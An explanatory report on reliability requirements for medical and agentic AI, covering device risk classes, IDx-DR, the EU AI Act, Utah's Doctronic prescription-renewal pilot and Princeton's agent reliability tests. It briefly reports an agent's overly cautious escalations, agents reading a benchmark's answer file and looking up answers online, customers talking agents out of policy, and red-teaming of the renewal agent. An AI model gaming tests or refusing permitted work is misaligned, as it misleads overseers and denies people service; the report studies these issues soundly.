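Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, the manufacturer chooses a safety class by assuming that the software will fail and asking what could happen after safeguards outside it have had their effect. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely the software is to fail. Software belongs in class A if no unacceptable risk remains, class B if someone could suffer a non-serious injury, and class C if someone could die or be seriously injured. Higher classes require more rigorous design and testing, much as higher assurance levels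 do for airliner software.

Assuming failure makes sense for a programming fault, such as attaching a result to the wrong patient's record, because it is hard to measure how often an unknown fault will occur. It is less useful for the 25 cases that IDx-DR missed, since the software may have been working exactly as designed and a trial can measure how often such errors occur. Developers of AI agents face both kinds of error.

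In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a matrix that sorts medical software into categories by the patient's condition and by how much the software decides. Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software guides the next step in care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
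| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

IDx-DR probably belongs in category III, because it diagnoses a serious condition. If the same software only helped a specialist decide which patients to see first, it would drop to category II. The matrix is more precise than a single high-risk tier, but it doesn't set a permitted error rate for each category.

### Changing the software after approval

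IDx's 2018 application included a protocol defining which software changes would be large enough to need a new FDA submission.

The FDA cleared version 2.3 in June 2022, based on a test of the new version on data from the original trial. Its sensitivity was 87.7% and its specificity was 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing old images is cheap and allows a direct comparison between versions, but it can't show whether patients or clinics have changed since 2017. If a developer keeps adjusting the device until it does well on the same 819 people, the results will also overstate its accuracy.

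The manufacturer's LumineticsGo system uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina, so it needed a study with new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which took place at eight primary care practices in 2023. The FDA again gave input on the endpoints and statistical tests.

Predetermined change control plans let a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance and then make them without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the planned changes, specify the tests each must pass, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for an eye-screening device might allow retraining on new images as long as the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity stayed above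 82% in patients whose data the developer had never used. The plan would not cover adding a second disease.

The same method would suit AI agents. An operator could agree in advance on a test for each new underlying model, with separate limits for ordinary and severe errors, and keep the old model running until the new one passes.

### Device law and the AI Act

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. The label warns that the device doesn't look for other diseases. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device didn't flag six of them. Those six results don't count as errors under the device's requirement, but a patient could be harmed if a clinic treated the result as a complete eye examination.

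EU device law also begins with the intended use and sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with stricter checks for higher classes. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but devices in higher classes must be assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that requiring this assessment automatically puts an AI device in the AI Act's high-risk tier. Class IIa and class III AI devices are therefore in the same tier under the Act, although device law sets stricter checks for class III. If a reform of device law let manufacturers certify more of these products themselves, those products would also leave the high-risk tier.

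In June 2025 the EU's device and AI authorities issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the medical device rules and the AI Act apply together. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance covers risk, assessment and changes planned in advance. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the Act doesn't change a device's medical class, and manufacturers can add its requirements to their existing quality system and technical files. A device can also go through one combined assessment instead of two.

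Manufacturers wanted their products to be regulated only under device law. During the Digital Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The final agreement kept them in Section A, with duties starting in August 2028, but allowed the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate device law. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

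The dispute continues in a separate reform of device law. The Commission's proposal of December 16, 2025 would move devices to Section B after all, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee voted on its version on December 3, 2026, largely keeping the Commission's text. The reform is not yet law, so devices remain in the Act's main regime.

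Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) argues that device law already has the institutions to deal with most concerns about medical AI, and that regulators could add specific guidance where that law falls short. It concedes that the AI Act deals more explicitly with bias and the quality of training data. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives the industry's objection that manufacturers will face parallel requirements under both laws. But TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers pay for these checks and testing organisations sell them.

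The two positions may be closer than they appear. In *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, points out that keeping devices in Section A did not change what developers must do, because a move to Section B would have transferred the Act's requirements into device law. But that transfer needs further legislation, and if it came late, patients could lose protections in the meantime. Keeping devices in Section A also carries a risk, because notified bodies may need a new authorisation under the Act. Team-NB expects that process to start in early 2027 at best, which would leave less than two years to finish it and assess every device.

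IDx-DR's claim covered one disease, which made it possible to set numerical targets and test them. The high-risk tier alone doesn't make that possible, but the Act's provisions on bias would address a weakness in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but they had only about 56 Black participants with the disease, assuming Black participants made up the same share of that group as of everyone analysed. A sensitivity estimate from 56 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a substantial difference.

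Black participants were also 28% of the people analysed but 47% of the 73 left out because the device or the expert readers gave no result. The paper reports no significant difference in race between the two groups, but a simple comparison of those shares suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 times. A device regulator could require a minimum sensitivity and a maximum share of unreadable images for each large group of patients, whichever section of the AI Act ends up covering the device.

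## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI agent could renew some patients' prescriptions, a first for the country according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The agent, from the New York company Doctronic, can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Whereas IDx-DR had to beat fixed error limits in a trial before clinics could use it, Doctronic's agent started on real patients with a physician checking every renewal. Utah plans to reduce the checking in stages.

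A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the trial. Both parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either party can end it at any time.

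Doctronic regards the agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a device. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the agent may renew

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks that the names match and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether they have had any side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses or laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the agent sends the prescription to a pharmacy, labelled as the work of an AI.

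The agent must escalate to a physician licensed in Utah if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't give them. When the agent can't identify the patient or read the label, it doesn't escalate the case, and the patient gets only an email address for technical support.

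The signed list has 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood-pressure tablets, contraceptives and antidepressants. It leaves out controlled substances because of the risk of abuse. Doctronic also removed all injectable drugs "for safety's sake", its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though he hopes to add some later. The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose.

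The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) also excludes short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. An agent with access only to pharmacy records can't check a patient's latest test results. But the memorandum gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent results matter, and both are on the list of drugs the agent may renew.

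### Three phases and no pass mark

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a prescription | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
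| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The signed text counts patients, not drug classes, and requires review of every decision in phase two. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, reads it the same way, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. News reports describe these phases differently. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) and Medical Economics (2026) describe the first phase as 250 renewals or decisions in each class of drug. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today the same in April, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so counting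 by class may be a later change.

With nine classes, counting by class would require physicians to review 2,250 renewals before release. It would also guarantee 250 reviews in each of the smallest classes, whereas counting patients guarantees none there.

The agreement specifies how much evidence Doctronic must collect but sets no numerical pass mark for moving from one phase to the next. It names the benchmarks in the table and aims for "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but it doesn't state what rate of agreement would count as equivalent. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that the agent must show "consistent safety" in phase one.

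Phased release is still a sensible way to introduce an agent whose error rate nobody knows. Few patients depend on the agent while there is little evidence about it, and a physician can stop its early mistakes. But phased release becomes a reliability requirement only when someone decides in advance which results would prevent the next phase. Suppose Utah had decided that a single severe error in phase one would prevent phase two. An agent that makes a severe error with 1% of patients would still have an 8% chance of passing, and one that makes a severe error with 0.1% would have a 78% chance. Even that strict rule would mainly catch bad agents, and could not separate good ones from mediocre ones.

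### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026, when the trial was still in phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. A first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. After a second physician reviewed that 9%, 97% of all recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

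Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. The table applies the published percentages to 250 requests to give an idea of the counts involved.

| Result | Requests, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 164 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 11 |
| Renewal recommended, neither agreed | 5 |
| Escalated, appropriately | 48 |
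| Escalated, too cautiously | 22 |

If the sample were this size, the share of recommended renewals that neither physician approved could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. The physicians may only have wanted a blood test first, so these renewals were not necessarily dangerous. But such renewals matter more in phase two, when prescriptions go out before anyone reviews them. At the same rates, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would end in a renewal that neither physician would have approved on the information available.

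The physicians who did the reviewing work for Doctronic, which needs high agreement to reach the next phase, and the decision to ask for more information is a matter of judgment. The office has started an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical board, lists it as "third-party validation of reported data". An outside evaluator could do more than validate the figures by giving the same cases to physicians who have no connection to the company and can't see what the agent recommended.

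The office welcomed the agent's caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it eliminated all the overly cautious escalations and no others, the share of requests renewed would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a less cautious agent would probably also renew some of the requests that the current one was right to escalate.

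Retuning the agent would also produce a version that the physicians had not reviewed. The agreement provides for regular updates, but none restarts the count of 250 or 1,000 patients. Mello calls a related danger "scope creep": once an institution has adopted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

### When physicians disagree

A second physician checked only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, which went from 91% to 97%. If both physicians had decided by tossing a coin, the same method would have raised the rate from 50% to 75%.

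Still, second physicians also declined to approve about a third of the cases that the first had queried, while first physicians had queried only 9% of all recommended renewals. If the second physicians were about as strict as the first, the queried cases were more doubtful than the rest, and the first physicians' queries were not just random.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair test of whether the agent behaves like another physician. It's a weaker test of whether the agent is right. Suppose each physician independently makes the right decision with probability p, and there are only two possible decisions. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 91% gives

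p² + (1 − p)² = 0.91,

which makes p about 95%. An agent that never made a mistake would agree with such a physician only 95% of the time. Anyone who demanded 98% agreement would be rewarding the agent for copying physicians' errors.

Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which some disagreements between the AI agent and clinicians weren't the agent's fault. The company's scientists compared diagnoses from 500 urgent-care consultations and found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. However, the study tested diagnosis rather than renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

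Errors that the agent and the reviewing physician share are more worrying, because they count as agreement. The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered. If the agent doesn't ask about black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and the patient doesn't mention them, the renewal looks correct to both the agent and the physician. A physician who sees the agent's recommendation before forming an opinion may also be biased towards it.

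An agreement rate also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. Doctronic partly corrects for this by rating the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the trial all the ratings were between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about the disagreements, but the ratings can't cover errors that nobody noticed.

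### A rare harm among 192 drugs

If none of the 250 patients in phase one has a severe error, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1.2% on the severe error rate. If phase two also has none, the combined 1,250 patients lower the bound to about 0.24%. These bounds apply per patient, not per renewal. Pavelle says many people come back for a second or third prescription, and a fact missing from a patient's history can cause errors in all of them.

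A rate of 0.24% is a good result for a mild harm, such as a week's delay or an unnecessary appointment, but a poor one for a harm that can kill. At that rate, the agent would make 240 severe errors if it went on to serve 100,000 patients. The true rate may be far lower, but the first 1,250 patients are too few to establish that.

Blood thinners are the clearest example. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical board, told the Inquirer that they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or other internal bleeding. Five of the 192 drugs, including aspirin, reduce clotting. If renewals were spread evenly over the list, about 33 of the first 1,250 patients would be renewing one of them. Even with no failures among those 33 patients, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 9%. The 0.24% upper bound for all 1,250 patients would therefore mostly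 reflect safer drugs.

Review after release also protects patients from some harms better than others. A patient loses little if a physician notices the next day that a blood test is overdue, but by the time a physician catches a dangerous drug interaction that the agent missed, the patient may already have taken the first doses.

Sampling in phase three is weaker still. With a 5% sample, an average of 20 severe errors would occur before one was sampled, or ten with a 10% sample, however rare such errors are. Complaints and reports of adverse outcomes might reveal the problem sooner, but a patient who has a stroke may not connect it with a renewal three months earlier. The agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, which the agent did not renew by itself.

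Doctronic could use the same review effort better by having physicians check every renewal of a drug that reduces clotting and 5% of the rest. If those drugs made up 2.6% of renewals, the same as their share of the list, physicians would review about 7.5% of all renewals, which is within the range the agreement already sets.

Tests with invented patients could show that the agent is reliable using far fewer cases than ordinary renewals would require. Suppose Doctronic gave the agent 300 varied cases in which a patient on a blood thinner has signs of bleeding, and it escalated all of them. Doctronic could then be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of such cases. If one in 200 real patients on these drugs has such signs, the agent would wrongly renew for at most about one in 20,000. It would take 60,000 ordinary renewals without an error to demonstrate the same rate. The accuracy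 of the estimate would depend on how closely the invented patients resembled real ones, who may be vague about their symptoms or not mention them.

A third party has red-teamed the prescription-renewal agent, meaning that testers tried to make it misbehave. They found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely and says that hard limits prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances.

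### Rules for particular drugs

In its May memorandum, the office proposed different rules for different drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the trial, along with other drugs of that type for the same reason. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or the related drug clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file.

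The office also wanted to stop the agent from renewing short courses of steroids, and to require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These rules limit what the agent may decide alone based on what could go wrong with each drug, and don't include an error rate. This approach suits rare and severe harms better than one rate of agreement for the whole list. The state's slides confirm that it removed one drug and clarified the process for some others.

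The office considered requiring the agent to see a patient's full medical record but decided against it. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend on the first or second visit that the patient share the record or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient refused. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

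The office conceded that this comparison doesn't fully justify using the agent. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The agent also handles only long-term illness, where missing information matters most. The comparison supports a single 30-day refill better than repeated 90-day refills.

The case for accepting some risk is that people also suffer when they run out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But after three months the office had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Without those measurements, nobody can calculate how many errors easier access would justify.

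The memorandum also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under the earlier review formula, a company that could lose only $200 would stop paying for a perfect $5 review once the chance of error fell below 2.5%, no matter how badly an error could injure the patient. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. These changes would bring the company's incentives closer to its patients' interests.

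### The call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who renew without a reassessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use.

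The state refused the next day, stressing that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if the agent missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the two later formed a joint working group.

The first of these answers is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which is to the renewals without a physician that begin in phase two. The third would be stronger if the benchmarks had numbers. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made the related criticism that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in pilots of this design. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board and urged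 it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In July the Inquirer reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

### First prescriptions for acne

Utah expanded the program on October 5, 2026. The three new pilots cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). They could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals and several possible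 long-term regulatory systems, one of which would require evidence from structured trials.

In Nolla Health's acne pilot, the company's AI will write initial prescriptions under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts one year and covers only mild-to-moderate acne (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*) and only treatments that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

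The stakes of an AI prescription depend more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new. The Doctronic agreement prohibits first prescriptions, which require the AI to decide what is wrong with the patient, while a renewal only requires it to notice whether something has changed. But if an AI newly prescribes the wrong acne cream, the most likely result is irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using it. For errors like these, a record of 250 patients without a problem, with an upper bound of 1.2% on the problem rate, may be enough evidence for a regulator. The same record would be far too little for an agent that renews blood thinners.

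## Princeton's tests of agents on repeated runs

The physicians in Utah's trial reviewed one decision per request, so their results can't show whether the agent would have made the same decision if the patient had asked again the next day. Researchers at Princeton University, including Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested this by giving agents each task five times. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured four dimensions of reliability: whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), can tell when it is likely to fail (predictability) and does little harm when it fails (safety).

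### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but they differ in pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs. Pass^5 is 80% for the first agent and 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for the second.

The first agent is easier to deploy safely, because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people. But the second is more useful if someone can check each result and a failed attempt does no harm. It has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, while the first agent fails the same 20% of tasks every time. An agent can try again when its program fails a test, for example, but trying again doesn't undo a refund it has already paid.

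Raising accuracy to the power of k gives the chance of succeeding on all k runs (pass^k) only if every task is equally hard and the runs are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an older result for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks for a shop. It succeeded 61% of the time on a single run and 25% of the time on all eight runs. The formula would have predicted 2% for eight runs, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Khanal and colleagues also found that the formula didn't hold in their own tests of ten open-source models on 396 tasks. An operator who wants to know pass^k therefore has to repeat the runs, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success over all k runs as standard.

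### How the Princeton tests worked

The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and calculation. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent for a simulated airline talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. A τ-bench run succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. A wrong answer key makes an agent that confidently solved a task look overconfident, and the agents' calibration improved after the faulty tasks were removed.

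Each agent attempted each task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the researchers set it to zero where the model allowed it. Any remaining variation in those models' runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

To vary the conditions, the Princeton researchers also rewrote each instruction five times with the typos and abbreviations of real users, made 20% of tool calls return faults such as timeouts, and changed date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

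### The measures

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the task's runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average outcome consistency over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. In the earlier example, the first agent scores 1. The second would score 0.36 after very many runs, but about 0.49 on average with only five runs per task. This is because it would succeed all five times on a third of the tasks by luck, so five runs make an erratic agent seem more consistent than it is. Two other measures cover whether the agent takes similar actions each time and whether its runs cost about the same.

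Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests, its robustness is 0.9.

Predictability has two parts. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. The researchers sort the N runs into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|,

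where the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of runs in each. An agent that is 90% confident in every run and succeeds in 70% of them scores 0.8.

Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The researchers pair every successful run with every failed one and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about 0.5. An agent that always states 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it got wrong. An agent that decides for itself when to escalate needs good discrimination, or it will hand over the wrong cases.

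The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in each task counts. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it excludes safety. The predictability component uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it rewards both calibration and discrimination.

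### What the researchers found

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, gives the scores of all 15 agents.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
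| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These two were among the newest models in the study, which doesn't cover models released after May 2026.

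Part of the contrast comes from how accuracy and reliability are scored. A weak agent can start with a high reliability score, which leaves it less room to improve. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails most tasks every time. Comparing how far each score falls short of perfect is fairer. From the worst agent to the best, the shortfall in accuracy drops from 83% to 20%, a factor of about four, while the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. By this measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

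Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order.

Most agents handled technical faults well but did worse with rephrased instructions. The fault test may have been too easy, though. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 10% of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would then reach the agent as failures.

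Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and sometimes got worse. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, yet most models' confidence was still almost no help in telling which tasks they had solved. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. An airline using most of these agents would have gained little by escalating low-confidence cases instead of random ones.

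Charging errors, such as refunds of the wrong amount, were the most common violation on τ-bench. The researchers also looked for unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and customers talking the agent out of following a policy. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The researchers exclude safety from the overall score because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically in the other 1%. If safety were a fourth equal part, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the overall score by only 0.025, and an equal rise in consistency would cancel it. The researchers want operators to treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset. Aviation similarly sets a separate limit for each class of failure.

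The safety score is an average, so deleting a customer database in 1% of tasks lowers it only as much as making a minor error in 4%. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas aviation's limits become 100 times stricter with each class of severity. An operator who wants to prevent deletions should limit them directly and use the safety score only for rough comparisons.

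### Agents that act alone

The researchers expect greater reliability from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person reviews. A programmer who rejects a bad suggestion from a coding assistant loses a little time, but when an unattended agent pays the wrong refund, the money is already gone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. This assumes that reviewers catch the errors, and they would have to catch 99% of them to cut a 10% error rate to 0.1%.

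In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, five researchers told the US government in March 2026 that autonomous work in critical areas will probably require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that no agent at the time came close.

The researchers don't derive this range from particular losses, but the earlier review formula shows roughly what it implies. If a perfect reviewer costs $5 per case, a 99.9% success rate justifies dropping the review when an error costs up to $5,000, and a 99.999% rate justifies it up to $500,000. The range also counts every error equally, although the researchers themselves argue that severity matters. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time could still be unacceptable if it deletes records in the remaining 0.1%.

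### Whether better models will fix the problem

In response to the objection that better models will become reliable anyway, the researchers say that only perfect accuracy guarantees consistency. Agents are still far from that on realistic tasks, and people keep giving them harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as in the example of the two agents at 80%.

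The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, and the rank correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents is about 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Much of the reliability does seem to come with greater capability. The clearest exception is discrimination, on which the most accurate agent has one of the two lowest scores.

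In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong. They note that a straight line through the results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last, with going from 99% to 99.9% taking as much work as going from 90% to 99%. That is a guess, and they say only time will tell. An operator can use the same tests whether or not they are right, because a model that has become reliable through greater capability should pass them.

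### What 26 tasks can't show

Running each of 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. An agent that commits a severe error once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of committing none in 130. Even with no severe errors, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the error rate. If repeated runs of a task nearly always had the same outcome, the bound would be closer to 11%. Repeating tasks measures consistency well, but it is poor at finding failures that occur only on unusual tasks.

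The way the study detects violations also limits what it can show about rare ones. GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models in the study, read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had broken a rule. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge catches that violation but also wrongly reports one in 1% of the clean tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, it would report about 11 violations, ten of them false. The dashboard shows violations in 1% to 2% of tasks for the best agents, so even a small error rate in the judge could account for much of the difference between them.

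The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. The agent with the highest robustness score, 0.99, has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, and ranks seventh overall. It would rank higher for an operator whose software often changes and lower for one who must treat all customers alike.

While auditing the software for GAIA, the researchers found that agents had access to a file of correct answers, and that many had looked up answers on websites that host the benchmark. They blocked both routes before the final version. They also corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so the consistency figures in the first version cannot be compared with those in the table above.

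### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate risks that don't appear in tests. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one try may still get a harmful one once in a million tries. The method measures the chance of a harmful answer for each test prompt, then predicts how high that chance will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

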